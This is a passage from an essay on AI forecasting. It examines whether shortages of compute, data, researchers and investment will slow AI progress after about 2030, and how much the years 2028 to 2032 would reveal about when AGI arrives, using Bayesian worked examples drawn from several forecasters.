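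The shortage could come sooner because many recent models activate only a small part of the network for each token, which saves compute but requires more data. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware and forecasting, estimates that such a model may need 240 tokens for each active parameter, compared with about 20 under the 2022 recipe. By his calculation, a model trained with 4 × 10^27 FLOP, which was possible in 2026, would ideally learn from 400 trillion tokens. The largest training sets that companies had disclosed contained about 40 trillion. Repeating text up to about five times works almost as well as adding new text, so developers could get the equivalent of nearly 200 trillion tokens from a set that size. But a model of 2028 or 2029 might need 1,400 trillion tokens, and even with 100 trillion tokens of text, developers would have to repeat it 14 times.

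Images and video might increase the supply of training data tenfold, though it is unclear how much they would improve a model's other skills. Models can also write their own training data. OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, or 36 trillion a year. This works best in subjects where a program can check the answers. Bengio and colleagues warn that in other subjects, errors can build up as each model learns from the previous one's mistakes. The supply of data is therefore more likely to affect how companies use their compute than when its growth slows.

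The supply of researchers limits algorithmic progress, which has contributed almost as much to effective compute as chips have. OpenAI had about 300 employees in 2021 and about 3,000 in March 2025. At that rate it would have about 30,000 in 2029 and 300,000 in 2033. Many of its staff don't do research, but Todd thinks the research workforce must keep doubling every one to three years to sustain progress, because each discovery makes the next one harder. He expects companies to find enough people until the end of the decade and then to start running out, unless AI can do the work.

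Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so a slowdown in chips would slow progress in algorithms and the growth of METR's time horizons. Todd estimates that two years of progress at today's pace would take three to five years if only compute growth slowed, and five to seven if growth in the research workforce also slowed dramatically.

### Longer waits between investments

Epoch AI also expects a slowdown for a reason that would apply even if no resource ran out. Investors don't know what they would get for a trillion dollars spent on AI, so they would rather spend some of it, see how the resulting products sell, and then decide whether to spend more. Each round takes longer as the sums grow, because larger projects take longer to build.

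| Investment in compute | What the company waits for | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Delivery of its own chips | 6 months |
| $3 billion | A data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | An upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

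Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. It estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and that this was growing 2.2-fold a year. If that trend continued, a company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer lead times push the date back to about 2035.

Lengthening investment rounds can delay a company's growth from $15 billion to $1 trillion of compute by about five years, even though that growth is less than two tenfold increases. Suppose the company multiplies its compute by 2.2 in each round and always finishes one round before starting another. It needs a little over five rounds to reach $1 trillion. If every round takes a year, it gets there around the end of 2030. If the rounds gradually lengthen from one year to almost three, they average nearly two years, and it gets there in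 2035.

The result depends heavily on uncertain numbers. Epoch AI thinks each tenfold increase might add only four months, in which case the calculation gives 2032. Some companies have also built much faster than the table suggests. xAI finished Colossus in 122 days, and Amazon has built data centres in eight months. But chip factories are harder to speed up, and the later rounds depend on them.

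The model also assumes that investors will wait for results, but in 2026 the four largest spenders often didn't. Between January and July they raised their planned spending for the year by at least $80 billion, before many of the data centres they had already paid for were finished.

### Nesov's estimate of 2050

Nesov asked how long it would take to repeat the growth of the 2020s once spending stopped rising. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips. Its site in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 much faster chips in 2026. That is about 160 times as much computing power in four years, or 3.55 times as much each year. If the trend continues, a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov thinks is just about affordable. In 2030 it would cost $770 billion, which he thinks nobody will pay unless AI has become far more capable.

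From 2022 to 2028, compute would therefore grow about 2,000-fold. If spending then stayed level, compute would grow only as fast as it got cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year:

log 2,000 / log 1.4 = 22.6 years

The next 2,000-fold increase would then take until about 2050. After discussing the estimate with other forecasters, Nesov accepted that the largest companies would probably still increase their spending by about 10% a year. Compute would then grow about 1.55-fold a year, and the 2,000-fold increase would be complete around 2045. One of the other forecasters calculated almost the same growth rate from the output of chip factories, without using budgets, and Todd's rate is also nearly identical.

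Nesov expects growth to be less smooth than this, because investment might collapse in the early 2030s and then recover from a lower level. He also doesn't consider the scenario especially likely, because it assumes that AI has no transformative commercial success before 2045. A slowdown could also be worse than he calculated. Chips improve because companies spend ever more on research, which they fund by selling chips. If sales stopped growing, chips might get cheaper more slowly.

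### How the forecasts compare

The table shows how long another tenfold increase would take at the rate in each forecast.

| Forecast | What grows | Growth per year | Time for a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, *AI in 2030* | Largest training runs until 2030 | 4- to 5-fold | 1.5 years |
| Bengio and colleagues | Largest training runs until 2030 | 2.6-fold | 2.4 years |
| Todd | All AI compute from 2029 | 1.56-fold | 5.2 years |
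| Nesov, first estimate | Largest training systems after 2028 | 1.4-fold | 6.8 years |
| Europe 2031 | Power capacity of AI data centres in 2031 | 1.25-fold | 10.3 years |

The last row makes the slowdown look too severe because it leaves out improvements in chip efficiency. The calculation that leading supercomputers do per watt has grown about 1.34-fold a year. If that continues, the 1.25-fold growth in power capacity would allow compute to grow about 1.7-fold a year, close to Todd's figure.

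*AI in 2030* mostly covers earlier years than the forecasts below it, so it conflicts with them less than it appears to. Epoch AI argues that no obstacle is clearly large enough to stop the trend before 2030. By then the largest models would use about 10^29 FLOP, 1,000 times as much as the leading models of 2025. Even if that is right, growth could still slow sharply in 2031. The disagreement is mainly about 2028 to 2030. Epoch AI's evidence is strongest up to 2028, because companies had already committed money to the data centres they would need by then.

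The figure for Bengio and colleagues comes from their statement that supplies of power, chips and data would allow a 125-fold increase in training compute by 2030, or 2.6-fold a year over five years. But they also write that compute could keep growing at current rates until about 2030, which would mean a 3,000-fold increase. These statements are hard to reconcile, since they differ by two years of growth at the current rate. Like Epoch AI, they think forecasts become much less certain after 2030.

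### The case against a slowdown

The best reason to doubt the slowdown is that AI revenue has arrived far sooner than most forecasters expected. Revenue from the most advanced AI is now about $100 billion a year, according to 80,000 Hours. It tripled in 2024, rose 4.7-fold in 2025, and grew at an annual rate of 5.5-fold in the first nine months of 2026. Revenue would reach $1 trillion a year in early 2028 at the present rate, or in late 2028 if growth fell back to threefold. The $770 billion system that Nesov considered unaffordable would then cost less than a year's revenue.

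If the trend continues, AI revenue will reach $10 trillion, almost a tenth of the world economy, between 2029 and the end of 2030. Todd thinks AI that earned this much would probably be close to AGI. In that case, money for further growth would be available, and investors would no longer have to guess whether AI was worth the investment.

Four companies are investing $730 billion this year, about seven times the annual revenue from the most advanced AI. Some of that investment serves other products and will last for years, but for now the expansion depends largely on profits from older businesses and on investors' confidence. If revenue growth slowed sharply in 2027, companies could cut their spending long before they ran out of chips.

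Revenue also can't grow independently of compute for long, because companies need chips to serve their customers. If revenue grows 5.5-fold a year and compute only threefold, revenue per unit of compute has to grow 1.8-fold a year. That may be possible for a while. Dylan Patel said in March that Anthropic had so little spare capacity that it would have to discourage some customers, and he expected AI companies' profit margins to rise a lot. But if compute grew only 1.56-fold a year, even threefold revenue growth would require revenue per unit of compute to nearly double every year.

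More money would help most if it arrived early. TSMC invested only about $150 billion in the last five years, so AI companies with trillions in revenue could pay for a far larger expansion. But a new chip factory takes two to five years to build, so a company that earns its first trillion dollars in 2028 and orders factories with it will mostly get the chips between 2030 and 2033. Revenue might therefore shorten a slowdown without preventing it.

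Companies and governments could also get more from the chips that already exist. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that an American national project could gather the equivalent of 27 million of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips, which could provide about 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days. That is three times the projection in *AI in 2030* for the largest models of 2030. Cheaper chips would help too. Nesov calculates that if Nvidia and its rivals gave up nearly all their profit, the cost of a training system would fall by at most 60%, saving about three of his 22 years. Each of these gains could happen only once, so growth would then return to the rate at which factories expand.

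### Which estimates have already moved

Forecasts of demand have generally risen. In September 2025, Epoch AI projected that AI companies' revenue would keep tripling each year and reach hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. Revenue has since grown much faster than that. In January 2026, the four largest spenders planned to invest about $640 billion, and by July their plans had risen to more than $720 billion.

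In April 2025 the AI Futures Project expected the world to have 435 gigawatts of AI compute by 2030. It has since lowered that figure to 300 gigawatts, according to an earlier version of the Europe 2031 forecast. With growth of about 1.25-fold a year by then, the world would reach 435 gigawatts more than a year and a half later than first forecast. The forecasters attribute this to the limited supply of chips, and mainly of the EUV machines used to make them.

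Limited supply is also starting to constrain spending plans. In October, Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year from $175 billion to $170 billion. Fitzgerald reports that the cause was delays in capacity due from other companies, not a shortage of money. If supply is becoming the main limit, compute should get more expensive before its growth slows much. Memory chips are already getting more expensive, and in March Dylan Patel expected their makers to double or triple prices again.

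## Whether the years 2028 to 2032 will settle the question

If computing power grows more slowly after about 2030, AI has its best chance of reaching AGI in the years just before then. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in 2024, and Benjamin Todd's "moment of truth" is a later version of it. It is a good argument about when AGI is most likely to arrive, but it doesn't imply that today's methods will have failed if AGI hasn't arrived by 2032.

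### The argument that this decade decides

Aschenbrenner set out the argument in *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), the first chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He had once doubted early dates for AGI because it seemed arbitrary to give so much probability to a single decade. He changed his mind when he decided that people should be uncertain about how much effective compute AGI needs rather than how many years it will take.

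Effective compute is growing unusually fast. Moore's law, the trend towards denser and cheaper chips, increased compute by 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude a decade at its best. Aschenbrenner expected effective compute to grow by about five orders of magnitude in the four years after GPT-4 and by more than ten over the 2020s. Ten orders of magnitude would have taken about 70 to 100 years at the pace of Moore's law. If AGI could need any amount of compute in that range, most of the chance of reaching it falls in this decade.

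He gave three reasons why the pace couldn't last. The cost of a training cluster was heading towards $100 billion or even $1 trillion, after which spending could grow only about as fast as the economy. Chip designers were making large gains by specialising chips for AI, which they could do only once. And most of the people with the talent to improve algorithms would soon be working on AI. He thought that if the 2020s didn't produce AGI, it might be a long way off.

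Aschenbrenner also thought the world was on course for AGI, meaning AI that could fully do the job of an AI researcher, by 2027. He warned that this date was very uncertain and that a shortage of data could stall progress.

Todd makes the same argument but expects different limits. Aschenbrenner thought developers would run out of money, while Todd, writing for 80,000 Hours, thinks AI's revenue might pay for further growth and expects shortages of chips, electricity and researchers instead. He argues that progress will slow unless AI revenue funds the next round of training and AI becomes useful in research before companies run out of people to hire.

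This argument has four premises:

1. Compute and research effort grow quickly until about 2030.
2. AI's abilities grow with them.
3. The amount needed for AGI may lie within the range they will cover.
4. Growth then slows.

The evidence for the first premise is good up to 2028, and the limits on chip production make the fourth likely. The other two are less secure. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) consider it possible that abilities grow in proportion to effective compute, which would make progress exponential. They consider it equally possible that each further gain takes several times more compute than the last, so exponential growth in compute would bring only steady progress. They also think the present approach could either continue without major obstacles until the end of the decade or reach its natural limits by then.

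The second premise could also fail because some things take time however much companies spend. Todd mentions that AI may need years of data from real workplaces to learn some jobs. It may also need a new idea. If that idea has a 5% chance of appearing in any year, whatever the compute budget, the chance is still 5% a year after the slowdown, and the next five years are no more important than any other five. Aschenbrenner's switch from counting years to counting orders of magnitude works only if compute is the main thing missing. There is some reason to think it is, because more compute lets researchers test more ideas.

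### A worked example

Suppose someone gives a 30% chance that present methods will never produce AGI, however much compute developers use. If present methods can work, she thinks the threshold is equally likely to fall in any of the next ten orders of magnitude of effective compute. That range extends nearly as far as the evolution anchor, the most demanding one in Cotra's 2020 report.

At Todd's growth rate of 12-fold a year, five years cover just over half of it:

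5 × log₁₀ 12 = 5.4 orders of magnitude

Counting from the end of 2026, that leads to the end of 2031. If present methods can work, AGI has a 54% chance of arriving by then. Allowing for the 30% chance that they can't, the overall chance is 38%, close to the 40% Todd gives his fast scenario.

Suppose that 2031 ends without AGI. The probability of this was 100% if present methods never suffice and 46% if they can. The Bayes factor is therefore 2.2, which raises her belief that they never suffice from 30% to 48%. Five years and several trillion dollars of spending would have produced only weak evidence, which Jeffreys would have called barely worth mentioning.

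Todd's own estimates give nearly the same answer. He puts 40% on the fast scenario, 30% on a medium one in which AGI comes before 2036, and 30% on everything else, including a wait of decades. If the fast scenario fails, the other two each rise from 30% to 50%, which is a Bayes factor of 2.3. Todd says his estimates can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day, which is more than this 20-point rise.

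He is right, however, that the chance of AGI in any one year would fall. In the example, 4.6 orders of magnitude remain after five years. If growth continued at the old rate, the next year would cover 1.08 of them, so AGI would have a 23% chance of arriving that year if present methods can work. If growth, measured in orders of magnitude per year, fell to a third of that rate, the chance would be 8%. Todd estimates that in a severe slowdown, two years of progress would take five to seven years, and a fall to a third is the middle of that range.

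AGI may well be most likely to arrive between 2028 and 2032. That makes the period important, but if AGI doesn't arrive by then, that won't be good evidence that it can't.

The slowdown would also make the date harder to predict. At the start of the example, the middle of the range is 4.6 years away. After five years without AGI, the middle of the remaining range is 6.4 years away, because growth is so slow by then. When a reader asked the forecasters at the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should make them more certain about when AI will automate coding, they said that on average it should. They added that they might become less certain if the date seemed to be getting later, because the remaining probability would be spread over more years.

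### Changing the assumptions

The table changes one assumption at a time. The last column gives the belief that present methods never suffice, after five years without AGI.

| Change to the example | Orders of magnitude covered | Bayes factor | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4 of 10 | 2.2 | 48% |
| Effective compute grows 10-fold a year | 5.0 of 10 | 2.0 | 46% |
| It grows 22.5-fold a year | 6.8 of 10 | 3.1 | 57% |
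| Growth falls to a third after two years | 3.2 of 10 | 1.5 | 39% |
| The nearer half of the range is twice as likely as the farther half | 5.4 of 10 | 3.3 | 58% |
| The threshold lies within 20 orders of magnitude | 5.4 of 20 | 1.4 | 37% |
| The threshold lies within 6 orders of magnitude | 5.4 of 6 | 9.9 | 81% |
| The starting belief is 60% | 5.4 of 10 | 2.2 | 77% |

The tenfold rate is Genewein and colleagues' cautious estimate. They multiply yearly gains of 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from investment and 3 times from algorithms, then round the product down to ten. They also cite an estimate that algorithms improve sixfold a year, which gives the 22.5-fold rate. Doubling the growth rate changes the result only modestly.

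The fourth row may be the most realistic, because Todd sees a good chance that growth will start to slow after 2028. Developers would then have explored less of the range by 2032, so the limits that make these years special would weaken the evidence from them.

Only the narrow range of six orders gives a Bayes factor close to what Jeffreys called strong. To reach a factor of 100, which he called decisive, someone would have to have put 99% of the threshold's probability within the next 5.4 orders of magnitude. With the original range of ten, the factor reaches 10 once nine orders have passed without AGI. At today's pace, that would be in 2035. If growth slowed to a third of that pace after 2031, it would take until the end of 2041.

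The arrival of AGI would be far more informative. If a developer built it with present methods, that would refute the view that those methods can never be enough. The years to 2032 could therefore settle the question in favour of present methods. In the example, the chance of this is 38%, and the chance of a modest move towards scepticism is 62%.

A deadline is also a strong test of forecasters who were confident about it. Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei's February 2025 statement that AI as capable as a country of geniuses would come "almost certainly no later than 2030". If "almost certainly" means 95%, Amodei gave a 5% chance that it wouldn't arrive by then. Ord gives about an 80% chance that transformative AI won't arrive within five years. If it doesn't arrive, the result will favour Ord's forecast over Amodei's by a factor of about 16.

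### Ord's case for broad timelines

Ord argues that nobody should have short or long timelines. Well-informed people disagree so much that a narrow range would mean dismissing many of them, and they often turn out to be right. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years. He defines transformative AI as AI that doubles the speed of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals.

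If five years pass without transformative AI, the probability Ord gives to a date after 2038 should rise from 50% to about 63%. That is a small change, given that the supposedly decisive years would have passed. He thinks the uncertainty is very unlikely to lift until transformative AI is almost here, so governments can't wait for certainty.

Ord also points out that forecasters known for predicting early dates have wide ranges too. In March 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo thought AI that matches top experts at practically all intellectual work was more likely to arrive in 2028 than in any other single year, but he gave only a 27% chance of its arriving by then. His median was 2030, and he put 10% on dates after 2050.

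| Period | Kokotajlo's probability |
|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% |
| Next term, to January 2033 | 35% |
| The term after that, to January 2037 | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

If such AI doesn't exist by January 2033, only the last two rows will still be possible. They hold 37% of the probability, about two-thirds of it in the last row. One of the most bullish forecasters in the field would then expect to wait more than another four years, and probably much longer.

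Ord worries about damage to people's reputations when a year they named passes. Most people hear "2030" as a deadline after which they can complain, even if the forecaster meant a 50% chance by then. He expects some of this in 2027, because so many readers took the AI 2027 scenario as a sharp prediction. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Broad Timelines* accepted Ord's wide range but still thought most people should concentrate on the early dates. Accepting a wide range is compatible with concentrating on early dates, because a date can deserve more preparation than its probability alone suggests.

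### Erdil's multi-decade case

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median of about 20 years until AI could do all remote work, and a 30% chance of it happening within ten. He asked which trend people were extending when they got much earlier dates. No benchmark measures how much remote work AI can do, and extending the trend in labour's share of the economy would suggest a wait of a century or more. Erdil thought revenue was the best guide.

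People whose jobs can be done remotely earn perhaps $20 trillion a year worldwide. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach that level in seven or eight years, in 2032 or 2033. So even the simplest version of Erdil's method gives a date around the end of Todd's window. His median is later because he expected the growth rate of AI revenue to fall by about 30% each time revenue doubled. Growth also slowed for internet companies, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but, after inflation, has doubled at most twice since 2000.

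The first part of that forecast has been wrong so far. Revenue from the most advanced AI has doubled about four times since the start of 2025. Under Erdil's rule, those doublings should have cut its growth rate by about three-quarters, but the rate rose. If this year's growth continued, revenue would reach his $20 trillion around the end of 2029. If revenue tripled each year, it would reach that level in 2031. Growth that fast could still end suddenly, as it did for internet companies after ten years.

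He also estimated how much computing power AI workers would need. He expects AI to use at least as much compute as the brains of the people it replaces, at least at first. Eight billion brains at 10^15 FLOP per second each total about 8 × 10^24, which is 2,000 times the roughly 4 × 10^21 that Nvidia's data-centre chips could do at the end of 2024. Compute will grow that much by late 2031 if it keeps tripling every year, or by 2036 if growth falls to 1.56-fold a year from 2029, which Todd considers possible.

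By this measure, the supply of chips determines whether full automation could come within the window or several years later. But Erdil may be wrong about how much compute AI needs, since he admits that nobody knows whether AI will use compute more or less efficiently than people do.

Erdil and Kokotajlo are about as far apart as serious forecasters get, but the years 2028 to 2032 would do little to show which of them is right. In his March forecast, Kokotajlo gave a 37% chance that full automation would not arrive by January 2033. Erdil must have given that outcome at least 70%, because he put only 30% on full automation arriving in the whole decade to 2035. If it hasn't arrived by January 2033, the Bayes factor in Erdil's favour would be between 1.9 and 2.7. The two forecasts define full automation slightly differently, but not by enough to make the evidence decisive.

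A sharper test of Erdil's view is whether algorithmic progress becomes ten times as fast for at least a few months while the stock of compute no more than doubles. He gives this only about a 10% chance of happening over the next decade, because he expects shortages of experimental compute and real-world data to prevent it. People who expect AI to take over its own research soon think such a speedup is much more likely, so they could learn more from watching for one than from waiting for a particular year.

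### A firm prediction and the loss of reassuring evidence

Some sceptics on internet forums went further in 2025, predicting that AGI would neither exist nor be close on 1 January 2030. They noted that leading models failed simple visual puzzles that most people can solve, and that AI had hardly changed productivity statistics. One suggested that a better measure would be the extra profit companies make by using AI, excluding what they earn by selling it.

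The first half of the prediction, that there will be no AGI by that date, is easy to check but won't earn the sceptics much credit. In the worked example, present methods have a 70% chance of being able to produce AGI, and the chance of no AGI by that date is 77%. A sceptic who put that chance at 98% would gain a Bayes factor of only 1.3 if she was right, and would lose by a factor of 11 if she was wrong. The two sides disagree mainly about the second half, that AGI still won't be close, and nobody could settle that when the date arrives.

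Paul Christiano made nearly the opposite point in March 2026, in a remark that Wiblin quotes. He wrote that progress was at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected in 2021, and that forecasts of one to four years were consistent with existing trends. He added that "we no longer have strong quantitative indicators" against transformative AI arriving soon, and that people were "flying blind".

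In 2023 the best models could do programming tasks that took people only a few minutes, which was good evidence that they wouldn't replace AI researchers the next year. By 2026 METR's tasks were too easy to measure the limits of the best models, so they no longer provided this kind of evidence. Its absence doesn't show that models are about to replace researchers.

The remark is also a problem for the idea that we will find out around 2030. If the best measurements have already stopped working, observers may have less warning as AGI gets closer. AI's poor record at running shops still suggests that it can't do every job, but that record doesn't show how far AI is from automating its own research. Wiblin agrees with Christiano and thinks fully automated AI research is plausible in 2028, but he thinks it could also take until the mid-2030s, partly because nobody knows how wide a range of skills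 AI needs to improve itself without people.

### What could blur the result

New methods would make even the arrival of AGI harder to interpret. 80,000 Hours expects at least one new source of progress by 2030, and suggests that more fundamental advances, such as the transformer, come about once a decade. Suppose a sceptic about present methods gives a 10% chance that a new one will produce AGI within the five years. Unless people could agree on whether the method was new, the arrival of AGI would then favour the scaling view by a factor of 5.4 (54% to 10%). They might not agree, as people still dispute which side of the argument is supported by reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a decades-old idea that was new as a way to train language models.

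AI-run research could speed up the test. Todd thinks it might bring three to five years of progress in less than one year. At today's pace that is 3.2 to 5.4 orders of magnitude, about as much as remains in the example after five years. If AGI still didn't arrive, the case against present methods would be much stronger. But people estimate algorithmic efficiency from what models can do, so if models stopped improving, an outsider couldn't easily tell whether the research had failed or had succeeded without leading to AGI.

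Definitions of AGI will probably cause more trouble as AI gets closer to meeting them. In the Forethought essay, Ord compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers can see it clearly from far below, but the mist thickens so gradually as they climb that they can't say when they entered the cloud. Ord thinks things are already getting misty, and notes that a February 2026 article in *Nature* argued that existing AI should count as AGI.

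By 2031, AI might be able to do everything an AI researcher does but still be unable to run a shop. That would meet Aschenbrenner's definition, four years later than he predicted, but not Todd's or Erdil's. Ord's threshold depends on what AI does to the world, so slow adoption could delay it even after the technology existed. The four could therefore judge the same year differently without any of them having changed his mind.

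Companies have models they haven't released, so the public learns what AI can do only after a delay. OpenAI says its most powerful internal model can do the work of a human intern, according to Todd, but outsiders can't test that. A six-month delay would be only about half an order of magnitude at today's pace, too little to affect the example much. The delay would matter more if a company had automated its research without saying so, because outsiders would be growing more sceptical when they should be growing less sceptical. Wiblin thinks companies may also know from their own experiments how far training on checkable tasks improves other skills, which is one of the main things outside forecasters disagree about.

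Finally, people may deliberately slow AI down. OpenAI briefly paused some of its training in 2026. At 12-fold growth a year, a two-week pause reduces growth by about 0.04 orders of magnitude, too little to matter in a five-year forecast. If every developer stopped for two of the five years, the effect would be the same as in the table's fourth row, and the absence of AGI would raise the 30% to only 39%. The real effect might be smaller, because companies could keep buying chips during the pause and use them afterwards.

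Todd's probabilities apply only if there is no major pause, and a long pause is no longer a remote possibility. More than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies have signed a statement calling for an international effort to build the tools needed to manage the speed of AI development. War could also interrupt AI development. In February 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan before 2030. An invasion would probably destroy most of the factories that make AI chips.

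Forecasters could avoid much of this problem by tying their predictions to amounts of compute as well as to dates. Todd expects a model trained with 2 × 10^28 FLOP by the end of 2028. Someone who thinks present methods can lead to AGI could say now how likely it is to arrive by the time training runs reach 10^29 FLOP, and again for 10^30. A pause or a shortage of chips would then delay the test but could not excuse a failed prediction. Forecasters would still have to allow for better algorithms, which let developers achieve more with each FLOP every year.
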